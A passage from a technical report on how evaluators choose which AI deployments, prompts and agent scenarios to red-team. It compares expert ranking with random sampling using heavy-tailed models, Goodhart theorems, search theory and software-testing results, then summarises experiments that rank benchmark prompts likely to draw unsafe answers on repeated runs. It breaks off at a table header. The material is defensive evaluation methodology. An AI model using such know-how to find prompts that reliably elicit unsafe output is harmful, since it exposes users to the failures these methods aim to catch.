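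Subtracting ασ² from the logarithm means dividing the rating by exp(ασ²). With α = 1.5 and a typical error of a factor of three, the evaluator should divide by about 6, so a failure rated at 600 units probably does around 100 units of harm. The evaluator needs this discount because mild failures greatly outnumber severe ones, so many high ratings belong to milder failures that the experts overrated. The discount is smaller when the tail is heavier, so with α = 1.1 the evaluator would divide by less than 4.

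The discount is the same for all high ratings, so it doesn't change their order. Among highly rated failures, one with ten times the rating of another will typically be ten times as severe. The table gives the model's results for a large pool of failures with α = 1.5 when the evaluator tests the top-rated tenth. A random tenth would contain 10% of the harm on average.

| Typical rating error | Divide a very high rating by | Share of harm in the top-rated tenth | Severity-weighted lift |
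|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 46% | 4.6 |
| Factor of 2 | 2.1 | 41% | 4.1 |
| Factor of 3 | 6.1 | 36% | 3.6 |
| Factor of 10 | 2,800 | 26% | 2.6 |

The ratings in the last row are very poor. Differences in true severity explain only about 8% of the variation in the log-ratings, and an evaluator should not believe any single high rating. (The divisor of 2,800 only applies to ratings far above 2,800 units, since no failure in the pool does less than 1 unit of harm.) The experts would still find 2.6 times as much harm as the lottery, because the worst failures account for so much of the total harm that even a slight tendency to rate them higher is enough.

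The pool in this model contains only failures. Most items in a real pool may be harmless, and experts would also have to tell these from the failures. They could do better or worse than the table shows, depending on how well they make that distinction.

### When errors have a heavier tail than severity

The log-normal model assumes that huge errors are rare, but some errors are large false alarms. For example, a bug in an automated grader can give a harmless model a catastrophic score. An additive model, in which the rating is the true severity plus an independent error, fits these cases better. Whether the expert ranking beats a random draw then depends on whether the severity or the error has the heavier tail.

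Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a theorem about this case. They were studying how developers train language models to score well on an imperfect measure of quality, but the mathematics applies to any rating. Their theorem has three conditions besides independence:

- The true value has a finite mean.
- The error is "subexponential", a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. When the sum of two such errors is extremely large, one of them is almost always responsible.
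- The true value's tail is lighter than the error's by more than a linear factor. Formally, for some p greater than 1, t^p × P(value > t) ÷ P(error > t) goes to zero as t grows.

Under these conditions, the average true value of items rated above a threshold t approaches the average of the whole pool as t rises, so in the limit, choosing the top-rated items is no better than choosing at random.

An extreme rating can come from extreme severity, an extreme error, or a moderate amount of both. With heavy tails, the moderate combination is the least likely. Cunningham (2024) gives an example in *Too Much Good News is Bad News*, where a group of people with a high average number of Twitter followers probably contains one celebrity and otherwise ordinary users. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme severity, nearly every extreme rating comes from an extreme error in rating an ordinary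 failure.

For Pareto distributions where severity has tail index α and the error has tail index β, the ratio in the third condition is t^(p − α + β). It goes to zero for some p above 1 only if α − β is greater than 1. If α = 3 and β = 1.5, a random failure does 1.5 units of harm on average. Failures rated above 100 average about 1.7 units and those rated above 1,000 about 1.55, so a stricter shortlist brings the experts' results closer to those of a random draw.

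The condition is hard to meet when severity itself is very heavy-tailed. With α = 1.5, β would have to be below 0.5. Experts with β = 0.5 would be easy to spot, because one in ten of their ratings would be too high by more than 100 units and one in a hundred by more than 10,000, while only one failure in a thousand does more than 100 units of harm.

Between these extremes, a list of mostly false alarms can still be worth testing. With α = 1.5 and β = 1, about 99 in 100 of the failures rated above 10,000 are ordinary ones with extreme rating errors. But the remaining one is so severe that the average severity on the list is about 300 units, compared with 3 for a random failure, which gives a severity-weighted lift of about 100. An evaluator who checked only the first few dozen items would probably conclude that the experts were useless. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), a less technical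 account of the same research, explains that a heavy-tailed error is tolerable if the true value is also heavy-tailed and the error's tail is not much heavier.

A companion theorem explains why the log-normal model gives such different results. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error's tail falls off fast enough, as a bell curve's does, and the true value has no upper bound, then the average true value rises without limit as the selected ratings rise. In the log-normal model, the error follows a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, so the theorem applies to the logarithm of severity.

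Both theorems describe limits in simple models. In *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, O'Hagan and Pericchi review similar proofs that one source of information can lose all influence on a statistical analysis when it conflicts with another. They warn that the results do not cover models as complex as those statisticians routinely use.

There is little evidence about which kind of error is more common in AI triage. Kwa and colleagues measured the scores that two open reward models (automated raters used in training) gave to tens of thousands of texts. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. But these were general ratings of chatbot answers, and nobody appears to have measured how heavy-tailed human experts' errors are when they judge the severity of AI failures.

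Ratings from several experts add another problem, because some experts are more reliable than others. In *How Much Do You Believe Your Results?*, Neyman (2023) imagines 2,000 medical trials of treatments whose true quality has a standard deviation of 1. Random error has a standard deviation of 1 in half the trials and 3 in the other half. Nearly all the highest scores come from the noisier trials. The best estimate of a treatment's quality is 50% of its score in a precise trial but only 10% in a noisy one. After this correction, the top ten almost certainly come from the precise trials.

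If nobody knows how noisy each trial is, a higher score can even mean lower expected quality. In one version of Neyman's example, expected quality peaks at a score of about 2.8 and then falls, because a higher score is mostly a sign of a noisy trial. Similarly, an evaluator who merges several experts' lists without adjusting for reliability could fill the top places with the least reliable expert's picks. Quickly checking the most alarming items before starting full campaigns would remove some of these errors.

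### When experts overlook a class of failures

If rating errors are independent of severity, choosing models rated above some threshold can't do worse on average than choosing at random. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), an appendix to the same research, gives a short proof. For any fixed error, a model passes the threshold only if its failures are severe enough, and excluding models with less severe failures can't lower the average severity.

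The guarantee fails when the size of the error depends on the item. The appendix describes a case in which the ratings of low-value items have enormous errors, equally likely to be positive or negative. The ratings are right on average, but the highest ones go to low-value items with large positive errors, so choosing the top-rated items is worse than choosing at random.

A reader commenting on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* called the independence assumption implausible because a rating can work well on familiar cases and fail completely on unfamiliar ones. This objection is serious for AI triage because an expert whose threat model omits a kind of failure will underrate nearly every example of it. Those errors won't average out over many items or over several experts with the same training.

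A simple model divides severe failures into those that the experts' criteria point to and those that they don't. Suppose 100 of 1,000 deployments have a severe failure that the standard test would reveal, and the budget covers testing 100 deployments, or 10% of them. If experts have a lift of 3 on the failures they recognise and 0.3 on the rest, they pick 30% of the deployments with recognisable failures and 3% of those with other failures.

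If 80 of the failures are recognisable, the experts find on average 24 of them and 0.6 of the other 20, for a total of 24.6. A random draw finds 10 on average, so the lift is 2.46.

Now suppose the 100 failures would do 1,000 units of harm, with only 200 of those units coming from the recognisable failures. The experts find 30% of the 200 units and 3% of the other 800, or 60 + 24 = 84 units. The lottery finds 100 units on average, so the severity-weighted lift is 0.84, even though the experts found about two and a half times as many failures.

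To find the break-even point, write w for the share of harm that comes from recognisable failures. The severity-weighted lift is 3w + 0.3(1 − w), which equals 1 when w = 0.7/2.7, or about 26%. Experts find more harm than the lottery on average if recognisable failures account for more than 26% of the harm. With a lift of a on recognisable failures and b on the others, the break-even share is

(1 − b) ÷ (a − b).

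| Lift on recognisable failures | Break-even if lift on the rest is 0 | Break-even if it is 0.3 | Break-even if it is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 41% | 17% |
| 3 | 33% | 26% | 9% |
| 5 | 20% | 15% | 5% |

Suppose experts have a lift of 3 for familiar failures and 0.3 for failures in their blind spot. Raising the first lift to 5 would lower the break-even share from 26% to 15%, while raising the second to 0.8 instead would lower it to 9%. Experts can therefore protect against a bad result more by neglecting the blind spot less than by getting better at finding familiar failures.

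If experts can recognise a suspicious class of deployments but have no further skill within it, the 26% is that class's share of the pool. To get lifts of 3 and 0.3, they would spend 78% of their tests on the class. Concentrating on it finds more harm than a random draw if its share of the harm is larger than its share of the pool. A class that covers half the pool would therefore need to hold more than half the harm.

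The example in which the experts lose is rather extreme. A blind spot with 20% of the failures accounts for 80% of the harm only if the tail is very heavy and the blind spot contains nearly all the worst cases. Under the Pareto distribution, the worst fifth of failures do 80% of the harm when α is about 1.16. With α = 1.5 they do 58%, so even if the blind spot consisted of exactly the worst fifth, the recognisable failures would still do 42% of the harm and the experts would have a severity-weighted lift of 1.43. A blind spot of this size can cancel the experts' advantage only if α is below about 1.23. These figures apply to large pools, and in a small pool a single extreme failure can account for a larger share of the harm.

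If a failure's severity is unrelated to how hard it is to recognise, the blind spot contains about 20% of the harm on average, and the experts keep their lift of 2.46. But a connection is plausible in either direction. Developers can repair the kinds of failure they recognise, so the worst remaining failures may be of unfamiliar kinds. On the other hand, some of what makes a failure severe is visible in advance, such as whether an AI agent can move money or whether patients rely on its advice, so experts who consider the consequences could notice a dangerous deployment without knowing how it would fail.

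### What an evaluator can measure

An evaluator knows N and k, and can estimate the experts' lift on recognisable failures by testing some random picks in the same way as the experts' picks. In the example above, 100 random tests would find about 8 recognisable failures and 100 expert tests about 24. The estimated lift would be 3, but with so few failures the data would be compatible with a lift from about 1.3 to 7. The failures found among the random picks also give a rough estimate of the share that are recognisable, if someone who doesn't know their severity checks them against criteria the experts wrote beforehand.

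Evaluators can also measure random error in ratings. Azevedo and colleagues describe a method in which a company splits each product test into two random halves and uses the results from one half to predict the other. An evaluator could similarly have two groups of experts rate the same items separately. If the groups often disagree, their ratings contain a lot of random error. Agreement is harder to interpret, because two groups with the same blind spot will underrate the same items, and only tests of low-rated items can expose that mistake.

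Microsoft triaged proposed changes to its search engine, Bing, without this kind of check. In *A/B Testing* (2018), Azevedo, Deng and colleagues analysed 1,466 live experiments on such changes. Staff had already screened out some ideas using offline tests. In one area, these tests relied on human ratings and rejected about 20% of the ideas. The researchers had no data on the full set of ideas that never reached a live test. In a preliminary analysis, they found that the screening scores predicted the live results poorly, so the rejected ideas may have been as good, on average, as the accepted ones. If so, the screening had a lift of about 1.

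Azevedo and colleagues recommended that Bing test more ideas with fewer users each. They estimated that testing 20% more ideas with the same total number of users would raise the gains by about 18%. The value of the ideas was so heavy-tailed that a few large successes mattered most, and small tests were enough to detect those. The same advice works for AI systems whose severe failures show up quickly. But brief tests will usually miss a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs, and when each test has to be long, choosing the right systems to test matters more.

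The evaluator mostly has to guess the experts' lift in the blind spot. If the blind spot contains 20 failures and the lift there is 0.3, the experts have a 54% chance of finding none of them, compared with 12% for a lottery. The evaluator therefore can't tell from one round with no finds whether the experts neglect the blind spot or were unlucky.

Evaluators of AI systems have to assume a tail index, which is uncertain even with good data. For one of Bing's long-run measures, a straight-line fit to the 30 largest results gave an index of about 2.4, while a model of all the results gave 4.

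The share of harm in the blind spot is the hardest quantity to estimate because it depends mainly on the few worst failures, which a small random sample will probably miss. But a rough estimate is enough to choose between an expert ranking and a random draw. With lifts of 3 for the failures experts recognise and 0.3 for those in the blind spot, the expert ranking is better if the recognised failures account for more than about a quarter of the harm.

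## When random choice does as well as targeting

An accurate ranking of risks can still be of little use if evaluators apply it badly or spend too much effort producing it. Mathematicians and software engineers have found cases where random choice does as well as targeting or better. How far these cases apply to red-teaming depends on whether evaluators keep records, how reliably a test exposes a failure, and how much expert time each pick takes.

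### Searching without a memory

*Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (Press, 2009) studies security screening of the kind used at airports. One offender is hidden among N people, and the screeners know the probability p_i that person i is the offender. At each draw, they search person i with probability q_i. They keep no record of earlier searches, so they may search the same person many times. Searching the offender always exposes them.

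If the offender is person i, the screeners need 1/q_i draws on average, just as a die takes six rolls on average to show a given number. Averaging over everyone who might be the offender gives the expected number of draws:

sum of p_i/q_i.

Under uniform sampling, every q_i is 1/N and the sum is N. If the screeners search people in proportion to their risk, q_i equals p_i, every term is 1, and the sum is again N, so they gain nothing from knowing the risks perfectly. They find high-risk offenders sooner, but they waste many draws on high-risk people who are innocent, and a low-risk offender can go unfound for a very long time.

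The best rule lies between the two and makes q_i proportional to the square root of p_i. Raising q_i by a small amount ε shortens the expected search by about ε × p_i/q_i². At the optimum this saving must be equal for everyone, since otherwise the screeners could shorten the search by moving some draws from one person to another. The expected number of draws is then (sum of √p_i)². The Graduate Descent blog post *Sqrt-biased sampling* gives the full derivation and shows that this number is never more than N.

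Suppose one of 100 deployments has a severe flaw, and ten of them are each nine times as likely to have it as any of the other 90. Each of the ten then has a 5% chance of having the flaw and each of the 90 has about a 0.56% chance, so the flaw is equally likely to be in either group.

| Sampling rule | Average draws if a high-risk deployment has the flaw | Average draws if a low-risk one has it | Overall average |
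|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Proportional to risk | 20 | 180 | 100 |
| Square root of risk | 40 | 120 | 80 |

These averages assume that the search continues until it succeeds, but most evaluators stop when the budget runs out. With only 20 draws, proportional sampling has a 37% chance of finding the flaw, square-root sampling 28% and uniform sampling 18%. Proportional sampling remains more likely than uniform sampling to find the flaw until about 155 draws. Press's finding that the two methods tie on average is therefore a poor argument against targeting when the budget is small compared with the pool.

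The square-root rule can also account for harm. If a flaw does harm every day until someone finds it, the evaluator should multiply each p_i by the daily harm before taking the square root. A deployment whose flaw would do 10,000 times as much harm then gets 100 times as many draws. The rule also reduces the effect of mistakes, because a deployment whose risk is rated 100 times too high gets only about ten times too many draws.

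Graduate Descent applies the same rule to a search for several targets. That is right if the aim is to shorten the total wait until the searcher has found each of them. An evaluator who only wants to find one failure quickly should concentrate more on the highest risks.

### Keeping records

Targeting does better than random choice when the evaluator remembers which deployments have been checked and can go down the ranked list. If one check always reveals the flaw, finding it takes an average of 5.5 checks when it is in one of the ten high-risk deployments and 10 + 45.5 = 55.5 checks when it is in a low-risk one. The overall average is 30.5 checks, compared with 50.5 for checking the deployments in random order without repeats.

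Red teams normally know which models and deployments they have already tested, so the ranked list describes their work at those levels better. But several outside teams that choose separately from the same list of suspects, and don't share their results, come close to searching without a memory, because they may all test the most obvious suspect. An automated tool that keeps generating prompts from a fixed distribution can also waste runs by repeating tests.

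Repeated runs of a language model fall between the two cases, because one clean run doesn't rule out a flaw in a prompt or deployment. Suppose each run of the flawed deployment has probability s of exposing the flaw. After m clean runs of deployment i, the evaluator should multiply the original probability that i is flawed by (1 − s)^m and compare the results across deployments. If s is the same for every deployment, the next run should go to the one with the highest result.

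With s = 10%, the evaluator runs each of the ten high-risk deployments 21 times before trying any of the other 90. After 21 clean runs, each of the ten looks slightly safer than an untested deployment, so the evaluator should then rotate through all 100. The table gives the average number of runs needed to expose the flaw.

| Search method | Every run exposes the flaw | One run in 10 does | One run in 1,000 does |
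|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform or proportional, no memory | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Square root, no memory | 80 | 800 | 80,000 |
| Random order, repeated in full rounds | 50.5 | 950.5 | about 99,950 |
| Best use of the risk estimates, with memory | 30.5 | about 675 | about 71,000 |

Square-root sampling takes 2.6 times as many runs as the best search with a memory when every run is conclusive, but only about 13% more when one run in 1,000 exposes the flaw. Press found the same pattern in calculations with 1,000 candidates whose probabilities followed power laws. Square-root sampling came closer to the best search as the chance of recognising the target fell, because even the best search then has to revisit the same candidates many times.

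The risk estimates also shorten the search less when failures are intermittent. Compared with a random order, they cut the average search by 40% if every run is conclusive, but by 29% if only one run in 1,000 is. They still help a lot when the number of runs is limited. Suppose an evaluator has 20,000 runs and the flaw appears in one of every 1,000 runs of the affected deployment. Putting all the runs into the ten high-risk deployments gives a 43% chance of exposing the flaw, compared with 18% if the runs are spread evenly over all 100.

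Flaws can also differ in how easy they are to see. For a searcher without a memory, the best q_i is proportional to √(p_i/s_i), so flaws that are harder to see get more draws. Press compares this to searching away from the lamppost. For a searcher with a memory, the best next run is the one most likely to expose a flaw, so the search starts with easy cases and moves to harder ones as clean results accumulate. If the budget ends early, the hard cases go untested.

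All these results assume that the probabilities are right. If the ten deployments rated high-risk were no riskier than the rest, the ranked list would do no better than a random order. If the experts overlooked some of the risks, the list could do worse than random.

### Random tests against planned tests

Software engineers have argued about a similar choice since the 1970s. In partition testing, a tester divides a program's possible inputs into groups that the program should handle alike and tries some from each group. The groups can be based on the program's specification, its code or a programmer's suspicions. In random testing, the tester draws at random from all the inputs without grouping them. A red team that lists categories of risk and writes prompts for each category is doing a kind of partition testing.

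Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, trace the debate over random testing to two early books. A 1978 book recommended it for a program's final tests, and a 1979 book called it "probably the poorest" way to design tests.

Let θ be the share of all inputs that cause a failure, and θ_i the share within group i. As with repeated runs of one prompt, n random tests have a chance of 1 − (1 − θ)^n of finding at least one failure. If the tester instead makes n_i random draws within each group i, the chance is

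1 − (1 − θ_1)^(n_1) × (1 − θ_2)^(n_2) × … × (1 − θ_k)^(n_k).

In 1984 Duran and Ntafos compared these two chances by simulation. They gave each group a 2% chance of failing on nearly every input and a 98% chance of failing on fewer than 5% of inputs. This setup seemed to favour partition testing, but partition testing did only slightly better than random testing. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) reports that 32 random tests were as effective as one test in each of 25 groups.

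Hamlet and Taylor suspected that something in the simulation was hiding the value of partitioning, so they varied its settings. Random testing remained at least 80% as effective as partition testing in every variation of the original model. Making the groups more uniform, so that nearly all their inputs failed or nearly all succeeded, helped partition testing little. The gap was larger when the groups with the most failures were small, so that random tests seldom reached them. In one such case, partition testing found a failure 71% of the time and random testing 48%.

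Hamlet and Taylor concluded that partition testing, which divides inputs into categories and tests each one, gains its advantage over random testing by testing more heavily where failures are likely. Covering every category does little by itself. They proposed "suspicion testing", which concentrates on code written by the least experienced programmer, code with a history of failure, late changes, and anything that makes a designer uneasy. This is a form of expert triage, so the near-tie between random and partition testing is stronger evidence against merely covering every category than against expert judgement.

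The original simulation also had a failure rate of about 4% across all inputs, far higher than most evaluators of severe failures would expect, so even a careless method usually found a failure. When failures are very rare, the chance of finding one is almost the same as the expected number found. The ratio between the two methods' chances then becomes the lift, which can be large if the tester chooses the right groups.

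Planned tests can be more likely to find a failure than random ones when some kinds of input are rare, even if nobody knows which kind is faulty. Suppose an assistant handles ten kinds of task, one kind makes up 99.9% of its traffic, and each kind independently has a 1% chance of being faulty, in which case it always fails. Testing each kind once has a 9.6% chance of finding a failure. Ten tests drawn at random from the traffic have about a 1% chance, because almost all of them would land on the common kind. Hamlet and Taylor also make an exception for catastrophic failures, which may be so infrequent that only a deliberately constructed group of tests can expose them in time.

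### How planned tests can lose

Partition testing can also do much worse than a random draw. Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts always produce a severe failure. A red team regards 1,000 of the prompts as suspicious and can afford 100 tests. The table gives the team's chance of finding at least one failure.

| Allocation of 100 tests | If 2 of the 100 failures are in the suspicious group | If 50 are |
|---|---|---|
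| Random draw from all prompts | 63% | 63% |
| 10 suspicious, 90 others | 63% | 64% |
| 50 suspicious, 50 others | 48% | 94% |
| 80 suspicious, 20 others | 32% | 99% |

With 80 tests in the wrong group, the team is half as likely to find a failure as it would be with random selection. The failure rate is 0.2% for those 80 tests and about 1.09% for the other 20, so the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − 0.998^80 × 0.9891^20, or 32%. If the team's suspicions are right, the same allocation makes finding a failure nearly certain.

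The second row, which gives each group tests in proportion to its size, never does worse than the random draw. Chen and colleagues report a proof that this holds wherever the failures are. Because log(1 − θ) is concave, the average of log(1 − θ_i) over the tests is no higher than the logarithm of one minus the average failure rate. Under proportional allocation that average rate is θ, so the chance of missing every failure is no higher than (1 − θ)^n.

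Proportional allocation is also the only rule with this guarantee. Giving one group more than its share of the tests leaves another group with less, and the failures might be in that other group. When the numbers don't divide evenly, Chen and colleagues suggest giving each group one test, then each further test to the group with the lowest testing rate so far.

This safety limits the gain. When half the failures are in the suspicious group, proportional allocation raises the chance of finding one by less than one percentage point, as the second column of results shows. In an experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, a version with equal-sized groups and one test in each improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average. They recommend proportional allocation when the tester knows nothing about where the failures are, but accept that other allocations may be better when the tester has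 good information. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (Nair, James and colleagues, 1998) also defended partition testing against some of the earlier criticism.

*PSALM* (Zhou, Poon and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the guarantee for metamorphic testing, in which testers check whether several answers are consistent with each other. Testers can therefore use it when nobody knows the correct answer, a common difficulty with language models. In trials on eight programs containing 184 deliberately planted faults, the method generally did better than existing ways of selecting tests.

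A random sample also helps estimate the remaining risk when tests find no failures. According to Hamlet and Taylor, about 4.6 million tests drawn from normal use without a failure would give 99% confidence that a program fails less than once in a million uses. Tests of unusual inputs don't support that calculation, because they don't represent normal use. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) adapts ecologists' methods for estimating the number of undiscovered species to estimate the risk that remains after a series of automated tests finds no failures.

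### What choosing may cost

So far each method has had the same number of tests, but planning takes time, and a team that skips it can run more tests. Because 32 random tests matched 25 planned ones, planning was worthwhile only if it added less than 28% to the time each test took.

In *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, Böhme and Paul (2015) calculated how much longer a systematically chosen test can take before random testing becomes more efficient. In their model, inputs are divided into groups, and the inputs in each group either all produce the same error or all work correctly. Neither tester knows in advance which groups contain errors. The random tester takes one unit of time per test, while the systematic tester takes c units but never tests the same group twice.

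Suppose there are k groups of equal size and the aim is to test groups that together contain a share x of the inputs. The systematic tester needs xk tests, which take xkc units of time. The random tester sometimes repeats a group and needs about −k × log(1 − x) tests, using the natural logarithm. Random testing is faster if c is greater than

−log(1 − x)/x.

This limit is about 2.6 for 90% of the inputs and 4.65 for 99%. For groups of any size, Böhme and Paul derived an upper bound of 1/(ex(1 − x)), where x is the share of inputs and e is about 2.718. The bound is 4.1 for 90% and 37 for 99%, but it is loose. In their simulations, the actual limit at 99% never exceeded 7.

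If the aim is to find as many errors as possible in a fixed time T, the bound on c is

(T/k) ÷ (1 − (1 − q)^T),

where q is the share of inputs in the smallest group that contains an error. This bound can be very high when errors are in tiny groups. In one simulation, most of 1,000 groups each held less than a millionth of the inputs, and random testing found fewer than 3 of 20 errors in 10,000 tests. The systematic tester could spend up to 100 times as long on each test and still find as many.

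These limits apply to a tester who avoids all repetition but has no idea which groups are dangerous. Experts in red-teaming claim to know something about the danger, and their lift measures how much. Suppose a pick takes t hours to test and the expert spends another e hours choosing it. With the same total time, random selection allows (t + e)/t times as many tests. If severe failures are rare and the lift stays the same as the number of picks changes, experts find more failures per hour when their lift L is greater than (t + e)/t. The most expert time that a pick can justify is therefore

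e = (L − 1) × t.

| What one pick involves | Testing time | Most expert time at a lift of 1.5 | Most expert time at a lift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One automated run of a prompt | 5 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 1,000 runs of the same prompt | 83 minutes | 42 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| A campaign on a model | 40 hours | 20 hours | 80 hours |

The table assumes that an hour of expert time costs the same as an hour of testing. If an expert's hour costs ten times as much as an hour of automated runs, the limits in the first two rows fall to a tenth of the values shown. No expert can choose a prompt in one second, so random or automated selection is hard to beat when prompts are run once and scored by machine. It is easier to beat when failures are intermittent, because each prompt then needs many runs and the time spent choosing it is a small part of the total.

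Experts also spend time on the models they reject. A panel that spends an hour on each of 1,000 models to choose 20 spends 50 hours per pick. If each campaign takes 40 hours, the panel needs a lift above 2.25 to find more failures than a lottery with the same total budget. Spending 15 minutes on each model would lower the required lift to about 1.3, as long as the quicker judgements were nearly as good.

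An evaluator can also start with random tests and switch to chosen ones later. Böhme and Paul propose switching when the expected time until a random test reaches a new group exceeds c, the time one chosen test takes. With equal-sized groups and c = 5, the switch comes after random testing has reached 80% of the groups. In their simulations, this mixture roughly matched or beat the better of the two methods. It suits prompt testing, where random tests run quickly and soon expose the common failures. It helps less when selecting whole models, because even the first random pick may use up a 40-hour campaign.

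## Experiments on targeted and random choice of prompts and scenarios

Several research groups have compared targeted and random choice on real AI systems. In each experiment, a computer program chose prompts, test scenarios or recorded conversations. None of the programs chose among models, and no experts took part. The results therefore help show whether failures follow patterns that a selector could use, but not whether human experts can see those patterns.

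Lifts from different experiments are hard to compare because the highest possible lift depends on how common failures are. If half of all runs fail under random choice, even a perfect rule can only double the failure rate, but if one run in 100,000 fails, a good rule could multiply it by thousands.

### Prompts that pass a short test

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, looked for prompts that seem safe in a short test but fail in a longer one. They took 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark organised by risk categories from regulations and company policies, and ran them on two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B. They ran each prompt five times, and then 150 times in a separate test.

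The share of unsafe answers hardly changed between the two tests, at about 7.5% for Qwen and 0.6% for Gemma. But in the longer test, the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 to 1,554 for Qwen and from 84 to 290 for Gemma. Of the 4,923 prompts that Qwen had answered safely all five times, 790 (16%) failed at least once in the longer test. For Gemma, 214 of 5,610 (3.8%) did. Broadwater and Broadwater call these hidden failures.

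After five clean runs, all of these prompts look equally safe. The researchers ranked them in six steps:

1. Convert the text of each prompt into 1,059 numbers. Of these, 1,024 form an embedding, which places prompts with similar meanings close together, and 35 describe features such as length, readability and certain keywords.
2. Divide the prompts into five groups, keeping prompts with the same intent together.
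3. Train a statistical model on the five-run results from four of the groups, so that it learns which kinds of prompt fail. (The model, XGBoost, combines many small decision trees.)
4. Use the model to score the prompts in the fifth group, then repeat the process for each of the other groups.
5. Set aside every prompt that failed in the five runs and rank the rest by score.
6. Select the top tenth and count how many failed in the 150-run test.

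For Qwen, 201 of the 493 selected prompts (41%) had hidden failures, compared with the 16% expected from random choice, a lift of 2.54 (95% confidence interval 2.30 to 2.81). For Gemma, 40 of 561 did, a lift of 1.87 (1.34 to 2.36). Because every prompt had 150 runs, the researchers could calculate exactly what a random tenth would find on average, without relying on a single random draw. About three-quarters of Qwen's prompts with hidden failures and four-fifths of Gemma's were outside the top tenth.

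This ranking identifies individual prompts to test, whereas the forecasts by Jones and colleagues estimate how bad the worst prompt will be. Broadwater and Broadwater compared the ranking with simpler rules.

| Rule for choosing the top tenth | Lift on Qwen | Lift on Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Longest prompts | 0.82 | 1.64 |
| Shortest prompts | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Benchmark labels only, such as risk category | 1.25 | 1.50 |
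| Similarity to the five nearest prompts that failed | 2.40 | 1.68 |
| Share of failures among the 20 nearest prompts | 2.31 | 1.82 |
| Embedding and text features | 2.54 | 1.87 |
| All features | 2.50 | 2.06 |

Choosing prompts that resembled known failures worked almost as well as using the trained model. Choosing by length was unreliable. The longest prompts were a good choice for Gemma, but for Qwen both the longest and the shortest were worse than a random choice, so Qwen's hidden failures were mostly in prompts of medium length.

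The benchmark's labels, the closest thing in this experiment to written expert judgement, helped only a little. But the test made it hard for them to help, because the model had to score prompts with intents it had not seen in training.

An automated judge, GPT-4o mini, decided which answers were failures. One of the researchers scored 200 answers without seeing its labels, and the two agreed on 80%. The researcher rejected 17 of the 90 failures the judge flagged and found 23 that it missed. As in the experiments by Angell and colleagues, random false alarms can't explain most of the failures, at least for Qwen, because the same judge flagged only 3.8% of the Gemma prompts in question. Consistent mistakes are a bigger worry. The same judge scored both tests, so if it always misreads a certain kind of answer, the ranking may predict the judge's errors.

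The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen on 313 prompts from StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, using five runs and then 20 more. The results are too sparse to add much. With a safety instruction in place, the top tenth contained one of only two hidden failures, a lift of 4.98, but a random tenth would include at least one of the two about 19% of the time. Without the instruction, the top tenth contained 3 of 21 hidden failures, a lift of 1.41, and random choice would do at least that well more than a third of the time. When the researchers scored the answers with StrongREJECT's own rubric, the lifts were 2.46 and 1.25, each based on two failures found.

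A random tenth is also a weak baseline. Running 493 prompts 150 times each takes as many runs as giving all 4,923 prompts about 15 more. Each extra run of a prompt is less likely than the last to be the first to expose a failure, so spreading the runs over all the prompts finds at least as many failing prompts on average as running a random tenth in depth. It might also find more than running the targeted tenth. If the number of failing prompts grew steadily with the logarithm of the number of runs, 15 more runs per prompt would expose about 40% of Qwen's hidden failures, compared with the 25% found using the ranking. That is a rough interpolation between two points, but the recorded runs would allow a direct check. Running fewer prompts in depth would still be better at finding the rarest failures among those prompts.

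### Learning during the test

Broadwater and Broadwater chose all their follow-up prompts at once. A rule can instead choose one test at a time and learn from each result. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, tried this on 70 scenarios in which an AI agent serves simulated airline customers. They recorded 824 trials of an agent built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and then replayed the records to test selection rules. Each time a rule chose a scenario, it received the next result from a shuffled list of that scenario's recorded results. They repeated the replay 30 times with different shuffles.

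They also wrote a formula that gives each scenario an impact score for the consequences of failure. A scenario scores 5 if it calls for an irreversible action, 4 if it calls for a change that involves payment or needs confirmation, 3 for any other change, and 1 if the agent only looks up information. A rule's result is the sum of the impact scores of all the failed trials it finds.

Their main rule uses Thompson sampling, a method dating from 1933 for dividing trials among options with unknown success rates. It works as follows:

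1. Give each scenario a Beta(1, 1) distribution for its failure probability, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely.
2. Draw one random value from each scenario's distribution.
3. Multiply each value by the scenario's impact score.
4. Run the scenario with the highest product.
5. If the agent fails, add 1 to the first number in that scenario's Beta distribution. If it succeeds, add 1 to the second.
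6. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Suppose scenario A has an impact score of 5 and has failed in one of four runs, while scenario B has a score of 4 and has never run. A's distribution is now Beta(2, 4), with an average of one-third, and B's is still Beta(1, 1), with an average of one-half. If these were the only two scenarios, the rule would run B next about 58% of the time and A about 42%. The random draws give uncertain scenarios a chance to be run. As results accumulate, each distribution narrows and the rule explores less.

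A second version also learns from scenario features, such as whether the customer has to pay or wants to change a date. After every trial, it fits a model to all the results so far and predicts a failure probability for each scenario, including untried ones. The prediction counts as much as two real trials. An untried scenario with a predicted failure probability of 75% starts at Beta(2.5, 1.5), which has an average of 62.5%. Once the scenario is run, its real results soon outweigh the prediction.

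Maji and Ghose Chowdhury compared both versions with four other rules. The uniform rule runs the scenarios in turn, and the random rule picks them at random. The failure-rate rule picks at random one time in ten and otherwise runs the scenario with the highest failure rate so far. It treats untried scenarios as certain to fail. The "risk-aware" rule works the same way but multiplies the failure rate by the impact score. The table gives each rule's result as a share of what an oracle that knew every outcome in advance would find.

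| Rule | 50 trials | 100 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
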